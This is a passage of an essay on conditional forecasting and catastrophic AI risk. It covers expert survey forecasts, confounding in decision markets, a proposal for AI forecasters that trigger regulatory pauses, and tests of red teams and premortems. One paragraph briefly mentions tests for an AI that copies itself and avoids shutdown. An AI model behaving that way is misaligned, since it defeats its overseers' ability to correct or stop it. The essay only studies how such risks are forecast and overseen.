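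The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its expert panel about the speed of AI progress in a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The experts' median forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe were as follows.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
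|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. The forecasts also bear on McAleese's argument that delay could be harmful if advanced AI would remove other dangers. With rapid progress, the median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15 percent, which leaves about 5 points for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30 percent of the total risk to AI. If that share corresponds to the 2 percent in the table, the total is nearly 7 percent, and other causes again account for about 5 points. Subtracting medians gives only approximate results, but there is no sign that the experts expected rapid AI progress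 to make other catastrophes much rarer.

The panel compared slow AI progress with rapid progress, whatever the cause. The forecasts do not separate a slowdown caused by a treaty from one caused by a technical obstacle, although a treaty might have side effects that a technical obstacle would not.

### How accurate are such forecasts?

Forecasts of very small probabilities are very hard to test. Suppose one expert says that the annual risk of a large epidemic is 0.3 percent and another says 1.5 percent. A year without such an epidemic slightly favours the first expert, by a ratio of 0.997 to 0.985. It would take about 190 such years in a row to favour the first expert by ten to one.

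Small estimates are also unstable. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, the average probability of extinction given by superforecasters in the conditional trees study rose from 0.25 to 0.94 percent. Most of the rise came from two people, one of whom went from 1 to 4.2 percent. McCaslin and colleagues think that events in the meantime, or the exercise of thinking through 16 combinations of events, may have caused the rise. If the exercise was enough to cause it, the method changes the estimates it is meant to record.

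Some of these forecasts can never be scored. If a forecast of extinction is correct, nobody will be left to score it, and a forecast about a policy's effects can't be tested if no government adopts the policy. Even if a government does adopt it, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Scoring also depends on how the question is worded. The panel gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order did not count because the models had already been released.

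Forecasters can still test themselves on intermediate steps, as they did with the laboratory trial. The superforecasters were the most accurate in that test, and the virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the least accurate. The groups were small, so these differences could be due to chance.

AI systems have recently become about as good as skilled people at ordinary forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus contest, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual AI system. Adding more systems made the AI team worse, and a team of all 274 lost to the professionals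 by about 12 points per question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on its own test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from July 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it awards the title of Superforecaster. *The copier line* compares forecasters on the test with a more modest standard, the market price they had been shown. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it.

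AI forecasts could remove the main practical obstacle to conditional trees, which is the labour of interviewing experts, writing questions and collecting answers. An analyst could ask the same question about a safety measure in a hundred wordings and see how often the predicted direction of its effect changed. But AI systems' forecasting record comes from questions that resolve within months, many of which have a market price or a recent trend to start from. That record is weak evidence of how well they would judge whether a treaty would raise or lower a 2 percent risk over the rest of the century.

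## When does a conditional forecast show cause and effect?

Governments often adopt a protective measure because danger is already high. Adoption is then a sign of danger even if the measure reduces it, so accurate forecasts of the risk with and without the measure can wrongly suggest that the measure increases risk.

Suppose tension between two nuclear powers is equally likely to be high or low, and forecasters do not yet know which it will be. The governments are more likely to adopt a certain measure if tension is high.

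| | High tension | Low tension |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of adoption | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Risk of catastrophe without the measure | 10% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the measure | 8% | 1% |

The measure lowers the risk at either level of tension. But tension is high in 80 percent of the futures where the governments adopt it, so the risk in those futures is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 1% = 6.6 percent. Tension is high in only 20 percent of the futures where they do not adopt it, so the risk there is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6 percent. Both forecasts are correct, but a government that simply compared them would reject the measure.

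If the governments adopted the measure regardless of tension, the risk would be 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 1% = 4.5%. If they never adopted it, the risk would be 6%. The measure therefore lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points, although the forecasts seem to show that it raises it by 3.

A conditional forecast, P(U | C), covers every future in which C happens, for whatever reason. Statisticians write P(U | do(C)) for the probability of U if somebody brings C about regardless of what would normally lead to it. The direction of an effect depends on probabilities of the second kind, since R₁ is P(U | do(C)) and R₀ is P(U | do(not C)).

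Conditional forecasts can give the wrong direction of effect even if the governments are only somewhat more likely to adopt the measure when tension is high. If they adopt it with probability q under high tension and 1 − q under low tension, the two forecasts are 1 + 7q percent with the measure and 10 − 8q percent without it. The direction is wrong whenever q is above 0.6.

The same doubt applies to the surveys of experts. When biosecurity experts and forecasters estimated a lower risk of an epidemic if two safeguards were in force, they may have meant that the safeguards would themselves lower the risk. They may also have reasoned that a world with such safeguards would be more careful in other ways.

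In 2022, traders on a site that uses internet points put the chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year at 18 percent if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Other prices implied 5.4 percent if it did not. Traders who believed the zone itself was harmless could have produced the same prices, because a declaration might reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought and might go on to send tanks. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, still thought the zone itself would probably raise the risk, because it could bring NATO and Russian aircraft into combat.

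### The dispute over decision markets

In a conditional market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the organiser cancels the trades and returns the money if a specified condition is not met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to choose between policies. *My Best Idea* (2026) dates his first post about these "decision markets" to April 1996. He calls government by this method "futarchy". Voters or their representatives choose a measure of success, and the government adopts whichever policy has the better forecast on that measure.

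In his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, Hanson listed "decision selection bias" among the possible problems with such markets. One of his examples was a market on whether moving troops would lead to war.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, which Anders_H posted on LessWrong in 2015, gives an example in which the decision has no effect on the outcome. Americans are choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush and want to avoid a North Korean nuclear attack. There are seven equally likely scenarios. Kim Jong-un keeps power in four, of which Clinton wins two, and loses power in three, of which Clinton wins one. An attack occurs in one scenario that Clinton wins and one that Bush wins, and would occur in both whoever won. Choosing either candidate would therefore give a 2/7 probability of an attack. But the probability is 1/3 among the scenarios that Clinton wins and 1/4 among those that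 Bush wins, so a government that followed the market would choose Bush for no good reason.

Anders_H thought that a government could solve this by binding itself in advance to follow the market, since nothing else would then influence the decision. In June 2025 Dynomight challenged that idea with a thought experiment about two coins, and Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, turned it into a real market. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. People bet on each coin landing heads. A day before the market closes, everyone learns which kind of coin B is. The organiser then flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

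At the start, coin A is the better choice. But betting on coin B carries almost no risk, because if the coin turns out to always land tails, its price will collapse and the bettors will get their money back. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the site's newsletter, reports that the price of coin B rose to about 90 percent. Another user set up extra markets to correct the price, but they did not help.

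The high price was reasonable as a conditional forecast, because coin B would land heads in nearly every case where the organiser flipped it. But it was about 30 points too high as an estimate of the chance of heads if somebody chose coin B at the start.

The early price did no harm in Bailey's market, because everyone knew the truth about coin B before the decision. Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which the decision can come first. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market, a 2 reveals the truth about coin B, and any other number changes nothing, so closing and revealing are equally likely to come first. If coin B has the higher price until the reveal, bets on it count in 79.5 percent of all cases and win in 59 percent of all cases, so a $1 contract is worth 59 ÷ 79.5, or about 74 cents. Whenever the market closes first, the organiser flips coin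 B although coin A is better, which lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here. But by the same calculation, coin B would have a higher price than coin A even if its chance of being always heads were only 43 percent, and flipping it would then lower the chance of heads by 17 points.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson conceded that the price of coin B is far too high in both versions and that it would be a mistake to base decisions on a naive reading of it. He blamed a sequence in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and somebody then uses that information to decide. Anders_H had described the same sequence in a 2015 comment. Hanson thinks organisers can avoid it. In the second coin game, they could open a new market just before each possible decision, with three options: flip A, flip B, or wait.

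In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also accepted that decision markets estimate what will happen given a decision, not what the decision will cause. He designed a worst-case example in which a company should dismiss its chief executive but market prices favour keeping him. When he varied one of the example's assumptions, he found such reversals rare. This result is not very reassuring about catastrophic risk, because governments have an obvious reason to take precautions when danger is high.

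Even critics such as Dynomight accept that conditional forecasts show cause and effect if the outcome does not influence the decision and nothing else influences both. So the two sides agree about the statistics but disagree about how often these conditions fail and how easily people can avoid the problem.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a critique from January 2026, argues that the problem remains even if the market makes the decision. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square, which would make the country slightly worse off. If traders believe the market will approve such a luxury only when the economy is strong, approval becomes a sign of a strong economy. Contracts that depend on approval then rise in price, which makes approval more likely.

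The mathematical model in the critique assumes that approval is correlated with a strong economy rather than deriving this from the traders' behaviour. If prices already reflected everything that anyone knew at the moment of decision, approval would reveal nothing more about the economy. The argument is more persuasive if some traders have information that prices do not yet reflect, and markets are most useful when information is scattered in this way.

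### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to tell forecasters what the decision-makers know. If forecasters in the first example learn that tension is high, they will say 8 percent with the measure and 10 percent without it. If they learn that it is low, they will say 1 percent and 2 percent. Both pairs of forecasts show the correct direction of effect. Hanson recommends letting people with inside information trade. He also recommends announcing when the decision will be made, so that people can forecast just before it and no new information can arrive in between.

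For security decisions, this would mean sharing intelligence with forecasters or letting officials bet on it. The forecasts could also leak secrets, because an adversary who saw a published figure of 8 percent instead of 1 would know that tension was high. And a forecast made just before a decision comes too late to help anyone design or negotiate the measure.

Even with good timing, hidden motives can keep a conditional forecast from showing cause and effect. Dynomight imagines a billionaire who buys a company, dismisses its bad chief executive out of hatred, and then ruins the company out of spite. Traders who suspect this will expect the share price to fall after a dismissal, even if they think the dismissal itself would help.

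If forecasters cannot learn the state of the confounder, they can make a separate forecast for each state it might be in. The analyst then combines them using

P(U | do(C)) = Σ P(U | C, z) × P(z),

where z is a state of the confounder. In the first example, this gives the correct 4.5 and 6 percent. An ordinary conditional forecast goes wrong because it weights high and low tension by 0.8 and 0.2, their probabilities given adoption, instead of by 0.5 each.

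The formula works only if z includes every important common cause, and people may disagree about what those are. Each yes-or-no confounder doubles the number of questions, so ten of them would require 2,048 forecasts. According to *where are all the decision markets*, it is already hard to attract enough informed traders to such markets, though AI forecasters might reduce the cost. The analyst must also leave out of z anything that the measure changes. If the measure works partly by calming tension, comparing futures with the same tension after adoption would hide part of its benefit.

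Making the decision at random, as in a clinical trial, prevents confounding even by factors that nobody has thought of. The decision only needs to be random occasionally. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On a 20, the bets count and a coin toss settles the decision, while on any other number, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker chooses freely. Forecasters therefore have to predict what will happen after a coin toss, which gives forecasts of 4.5 and 6 percent in the first example.

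The forecasts must be conditional on a coin toss deciding whether the governments adopt the measure. Suppose the governments decided at random 5 percent of the time, but analysts asked only what would happen with and without the measure. The answers would be about 6.5 percent with it and 3.7 percent without it, nearly as misleading as before. The governments would have to decide at random two-thirds of the time just to make the two figures equal.

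Random decisions also remove a reason to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who will hire whichever of two developers seems more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60 percent chance and developer B 80 percent. An expert thinks the right figures are 70 and 80. If she reports them honestly, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because she has not improved the forecast for B. If she instead pushes the forecast for B below 70 percent, the manager hires A and pays her for improving the forecast for A. Her false forecast for B is never tested because B is not hired.

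Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reliably reward honesty only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If the manager will certainly not hire B, nobody can score a forecast about B, so the expert earns the same whatever she says about B. If an option has chance d of being chosen, the organiser can multiply the payments for that option by 1/d. A forecast that would earn s on average if its option were certain to be chosen then earns d × (s/d) = s on average, so the expert gains nothing by steering the choice.

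The disadvantage is that payments become very large for options that are unlikely to be chosen. A loss of $1,000 becomes $20,000 for an option with a 5 percent chance of being chosen, and $1 million for one with a 0.1 percent chance. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, show that the market's design can shift this risk between traders and the organiser.

Rare random decisions can also make manipulation cheap if officials look at the prices the rest of the time. In an example from the January 2026 critique, a coin toss picks the contractor 1 percent of the time, and bets count only then. Otherwise, officials pick the contractor with the higher price 80 percent of the time. A bad contractor that bets to raise its own price loses that money only if the coin toss picks it, which happens in 0.5 percent of cases. It could risk about 158 times the value of the contract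 and still break even on average.

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) used the remedy in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They had 162 social scientists bet on whether the results of 41 published experiments would hold up if repeated. They promised to repeat the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 of the other 17 chosen at random, and to scale payments to match the odds of an experiment being chosen. The results held up for 83 percent of the top group and 33 percent of the bottom group. This shows that such a market can work, but not that it can estimate the effect of a decision, because repeating an experiment does not change whether its finding is true.

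Random decisions are much harder to accept when a catastrophe is possible. If the whole gap between 18 and 5.4 percent in the no-fly market had been causal, and NATO would otherwise not have declared a zone, Dynomight's die would have given the zone a 1 in 40 chance and added about 0.3 percentage points to the risk of a nuclear launch. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the changes that a market would otherwise approve, which should usually do less harm than randomly adopting changes it would reject. But random rejection gives a clean estimate only of what happens without the change.

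### Forecasts as a trigger for AI regulation

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes using AI forecasters to help regulate the leading AI companies. A government agency or its contractor would run several forecasting models, which he calls evaluators, with read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would estimate the probability of specific disasters over periods of 1 to 12 months if the company carried on as planned.

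If the estimates crossed a threshold, the regulator would intervene, most naturally by pausing development. People would then audit the company, and work would resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. Abaluck leaves the exact threshold open, but says a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would demand immediate action.

In one of his sample questions, the evaluators would assume that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. They would estimate the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident then kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a necessary or substantial cause.

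The proposal already includes two of Hanson's remedies, because the evaluators would see much of what the company sees and could update their forecasts until the moment of decision. But the rule for ending a pause could repeat the mistake about coin B. Suppose a paused model is equally likely to be safe, with a 0.1 percent risk of disaster, or dangerous, with a 5 percent risk. An audit will show which it is, and the regulator will let work resume only if the model is safe. So even before the audit, the correct forecast of the risk if work resumes is 0.1 percent. Resuming immediately, without the audit, would carry a risk of 2.55 percent. A regulator who mistook the first figure for the risk of resuming immediately might end the pause without the audit on which that figure depends. The evaluators should therefore forecast the risk of resuming immediately, not at some later date.

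Abaluck accepts that counterfactual forecasts, which estimate how the risk would change under different regulatory responses, matter more in principle for decisions than conditional ones. However, he expects them to depend heavily on the details of each response. Conditional forecasts can show that some action is needed, he writes, but "they do not reveal the right action". If the risk is 5 percent when a company carries on, a pause might cut it to 1 percent, or raise it to 7 percent by letting a less careful rival take the lead. To find out which is more likely, the regulator could ask the evaluators about a few precisely described orders, such as a three-month pause or a release with checks on customers. The evaluators would have to assume that the regulator would issue each order regardless of what it learned later.

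The most alarming forecasts would also be impossible to score, because a forecast above the threshold would stop the release it was about. Chen and colleagues' reasoning implies that no scoring system could then reliably reward honesty. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes a related conflict in AI agents that report how confident they are and need approval to act. In theory, letting a few randomly chosen releases go ahead despite a forecast of disaster would solve the scoring problem, but no regulator should accept that. Abaluck would instead test the evaluators on more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents, though success on these would be only weak evidence of how well they judge a pause.

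## Do red teams and assigned critics catch errors of direction?

Forecasters who all overlook the same harmful pathway will agree with one another and be wrong, and averaging their answers will not help. Organisations try to catch such mistakes with red teams, which here means people assigned to find faults in an analysis or a plan. (AI companies also use the term for testers who attack a model.)

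A critic can show that a plan may fail without showing that it may do harm. Before the heart-drug trial of 1987, a critic could have warned that the drugs might not suppress premature beats, that patients might stop taking them, or that the beats might be unrelated to sudden death. These warnings are sensible, but none suggests that the drugs would kill people. A critic had to ask why more patients might die with the drugs than without them to reach that idea.

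| Method | What people do | Do they consider the opposite effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | One person argues against the favoured view, whatever they really think | Only if the advocate chooses that argument |
| Competing teams | Two groups analyse the same question separately and defend their conclusions | Only if the organiser gives them opposite directions to defend |
| Premortem | A team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why | Not necessarily, since a plan with no effect has also failed |
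| Analysis of competing hypotheses | An analyst rates each piece of evidence against every hypothesis | Only if harm is on the list of hypotheses |
| Adversarial collaboration | People who disagree look together for evidence that would change their minds | Only if they disagree about the direction |

None of these methods makes anyone consider the opposite effect, though an organiser could add the question to any of them in one sentence.

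### Critics who mean it

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether it matters if critics believe their own criticism. She recounts two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four considered how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, so the researchers could script every message. Each participant favoured less than $150,000 and saw two others agree. In some groups the remaining member agreed too. In others that person argued for a high award, using the same arguments whether they were offered as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

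Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position.

In the later experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, 2001) varied what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Even when everyone knew that the advocate believed the argument, the group produced no more solutions to a management problem, and no better ones. A sincere dissenter with the same script led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a part because they cannot change that person's mind.

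These results concern how people think rather than whether they reach the right answer, which the compensation case didn't have. Assigned critics may also do better in groups that already disagree. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) describes groups of three who divided money between two alternatives over several rounds. Groups were less inclined to keep backing a losing choice if their members started with different preferences and one of them also played devil's advocate.

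For a disputed safety measure, it therefore seems better to recruit someone who already thinks the measure is harmful than to assign someone to argue that it is. The Catholic Church created the post of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and ended the traditional role in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa, it instead heard from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, so a sincere critic may also fail to change the decision.

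### Premortems and the 30 percent claim

In a premortem, the leader describes a plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each team member privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, and the project manager uses the full list to strengthen the plan. This lets people raise doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves out of politeness.

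In a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened, but, as Collins points out in *The premortem*, the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. Gary Klein, who devised the premortem, misstated this finding in Harvard Business Review's *Performing a Project Premortem*, where he wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Others have repeated his claim, including *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019). Extra reasons don't help if they are wrong, and Tversky and Koehler's experiments suggest that a longer list can make harm seem more probable merely by being longer.

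Collins also describes two experiments on the full method. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Students who did a premortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. Their confidence also rose the most after they suggested improvements. The students judged the plan only on paper, so we can't tell how much confidence it deserved.

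The other experiment, by Gallop and colleagues in 2016, comes closer to testing critics against what actually happened. Teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some serious risks. A panel of senior academics judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and they were better at finding the risks the real planners had missed.

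Other results are mixed. *Improving Planning*, a 2017 master's thesis, reports three experiments. In one, army cadets who used premortems committed fewer fouls in field exercises than those who used the standard military method. The other two compared premortems with imagining the worst case. Among 72 people, the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions produced, but among another 82, premortems produced more reasons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found that 53 students lost more confidence in a cybersecurity plan after imagining its failure than after imagining its success or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, working in groups made no significant difference.

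Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer ran the largest set of studies, *Problems with Premortems*, in which 2,345 people made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems lowered people's confidence, but also led them to blame their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. This matters especially for errors of direction, because if planners react in the same way, they will think of events that could defeat the plan and overlook the harm that the plan itself could cause.

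People may also find the right problem without changing the plan. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams that listed an average of 17.8 reasons why their projects might fail. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, but few teams simplified their designs.

### Rating evidence against every hypothesis

Intelligence agencies teach the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The analyst draws a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 to +2. She drops evidence that does not distinguish between the hypotheses, adds up only the negative ratings, and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. She then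 checks whether a different reading of the key evidence would change the answer, and lists future events that would support or undermine it.

Ignoring the positive ratings can lead to odd conclusions. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support the view that a measure lowers the risk and a fifth strongly contradicts it, for a score of −2. The view that the measure does nothing has almost no support but only one mild contradiction, for a score of −1. An analyst following the rules of ACH should then conclude that the measure does nothing.

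Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half, chosen at random, had a half-day of training in ACH and had to use it. Everyone then judged which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him, such as the language he spoke. The Dengo were the largest tribe, but by Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence) he was most likely to be a Conda, at 46 percent.

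| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Considered how informative each fact was | 80% | 32% |
| Checked whether different assumptions would change the answer | 60% | 4% |
| Took the sizes of the tribes into account | 12% | 52% |

Guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule to count only contrary evidence, and 9 reached a conclusion that did not match their own ratings. None of the 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning the researchers could check had such a mismatch. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from ACH. It also could not test whether analysts would think of the right hypotheses, the step that matters most for errors of direction, because the researchers supplied all four.

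The same analysts also gave a probability for each of the four tribes. These should add up to 100 percent, but the total averaged 177 percent among the trained analysts and 154 percent among the untrained. The researchers adjusted each analyst's answers to total 100. For example, answers of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent add up to 120, so they subtracted 5 points from each. Across all 50 analysts, this correction cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging everyone's corrected answers cut it to 9.

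A person who knew nothing and said 25 percent for every tribe would have had an average error of 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst's even after the correction. The average of all 50 analysts had a smaller error than that and came closer to the right order of the tribes. The correction alone can't fix an error of direction, because taking the same amount off each probability does not change which is largest. An analyst who wrongly thinks a measure is more likely to raise the risk than to lower it will still think so afterwards. Averaging can fix the error only if most of the group does not share it.

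Dhami and colleagues recommend methods with better evidence, including one called "consider the opposite". In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston found that people were less inclined to dismiss evidence against their own view if they imagined how they would have reacted if it had supported that view. This instruction at least concerns direction, but the direction of the evidence rather than of a plan's effect.

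*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence among national security officials. But training can make people less confident in all their judgments without helping them tell the good ones from the bad.

### What happened after October 1973

On 3 October 1973 a CIA report relayed a Syrian officer's opinion that his army was massing near Israel because it feared an Israeli attack. Three days later Syria and Egypt attacked Israel. American analysts had seen the build-up and misjudged its purpose. William Colby, the new director of central intelligence, told Henry Kissinger that the agencies needed an automatic challenge to their consensus.

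His staff took until November 1974 to finish a proposal. The current and former managers they interviewed for it objected that many papers had tight deadlines, that role-playing pushes a critic towards extreme positions, and that the agencies' own analysts could best argue out their differences among themselves. One official asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to believe. The staff noticed that managers were generally most willing to accept the options least likely to have a real effect.

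In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson suggested a compromise in which the agencies would normally appoint a devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do great damage if wrong. The historical record contains no sign that Colby acted on this. The episode shows that people can agree they need a critic and still not appoint one for more than a year. It can't show whether a devil's advocate would have foreseen the war.

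The government tried competing teams in 1976, when outsiders challenged its analysts on Soviet weapons. The teams on missile accuracy and air defences worked constructively and out of public view. Another team studied the much broader question of Soviet aims. It wrote a long attack on the government's analysts, and the attack soon leaked. Whether a policy makes war more likely is a similarly broad question, so anyone who sets up competing teams to study it should expect similar trouble unless they narrow the question.

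Interest in organised criticism revived after the attacks of September 2001, and a 2004 law required the new director of national intelligence to have alternative analyses done. But Artner, Girven and Bruce conducted interviews in 2014 for *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* and found that no agency routinely measured whether such methods improved its work. In a small sample of intelligence papers, those that used the methods covered a wider range of possible outcomes, but the study did not establish whether they were more accurate.

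Officials also have reasons to keep criticism off the record. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that news of a premortem may leak to the press or Congress, and that participants may use the exercise to water down a strategy. Miller and Rosenblum have therefore run premortems quietly, in a trusted group and without written notes. This probably makes people more candid, but it prevents anyone from checking later whether the warnings were right.

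### Opponents who look for evidence together

In an adversarial collaboration, the critics hold their views sincerely and both sides help decide what counts as evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 specialists who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

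| Median estimate of the risk by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their estimates. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, while its absence would reassure the worried group. But on average, the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 5 percent of the gap, or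 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, 40 percent among the worried and 30 percent among the sceptics. Events before 2030 can therefore do little to settle a dispute about the four centuries that follow.

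The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the lack of movement in their views may not be typical. The groups also disagreed about the size of a risk, not about whether a measure would raise or lower it. A dispute about a measure might be easier to settle, because some of the steps by which it works may be visible within a few years.

### Two teams with opposite directions

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new levee will increase flood deaths by attracting newcomers. One team argues that it will and the other that it won't. They look for a break-even point that both accept. If the levee cuts each resident's yearly chance of drowning from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,500, and newcomers arrive from places where floods kill nobody, then deaths rise only if the levee makes the local population more than 2.5 times its size without the levee. The teams then disagree about how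 many people will move in, and migration can be counted.

The teams then need evidence that will arrive in time to be useful. Before looking, they might agree that building permits have an 80 percent chance of doubling within two years if the levee is going to cause that much growth, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, an official who started at 50 percent should become 80 percent confident that the levee will increase deaths if permits double, and 20 percent confident if they don't. The official would learn almost nothing from seeing the levee survive an ordinary flood, because both teams expect that. A team that can't name any result that would change its mind is of little use in this exercise.

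Researchers have tested some parts of such a procedure separately.

| Part of the procedure | Closest test so far |
|---|---|
| Staff each team with people who believe its case | Nemeth and colleagues found that sincere dissent led to more and better solutions, but did not test judgments of direction |
| Have members write down pathways alone before they talk | Premortems produced better lists of risks than brainstorming in the torpedo experiment |
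| Agree in advance what evidence would change minds | The Forecasting Research Institute did this for the level of AI risk, with little movement |
| Average the estimates of several independent judges | Averaging reduced errors about the captured man's tribe |
| Give the teams opposite directions to defend | None of these experiments did this and checked the answer |

Researchers could test the whole procedure on completed medical trials. They could give teams only what doctors knew before a trial began, choose treatments obscure enough that nobody remembers the result, and include plenty that turned out to do harm. If ordinary analysts judged the direction correctly 60 percent of the time and opposing teams did so 75 percent of the time, about 150 independent judgments with each method would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

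## Do evaluations of AI models lower or raise catastrophic risk?

Two teams assigned to argue opposite sides could each make a reasonable case. One would argue that evaluations lower risk because developers can't guard against a danger they haven't found. The other would argue that evaluations raise it because a good result makes people careless, published scores encourage competition, and some tests have themselves done harm. R₀ here is the risk if developers built similar models but didn't run such tests or publish results.

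### Tests that led to safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than it had used before. These protections made it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and limited the help it could give with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a wide range of tests that the company ran before the release, as its safety policy required. The tests did not settle whether the model had crossed the policy's danger threshold, but that uncertainty was enough for Anthropic to add the protections, which it called precautionary and provisional.

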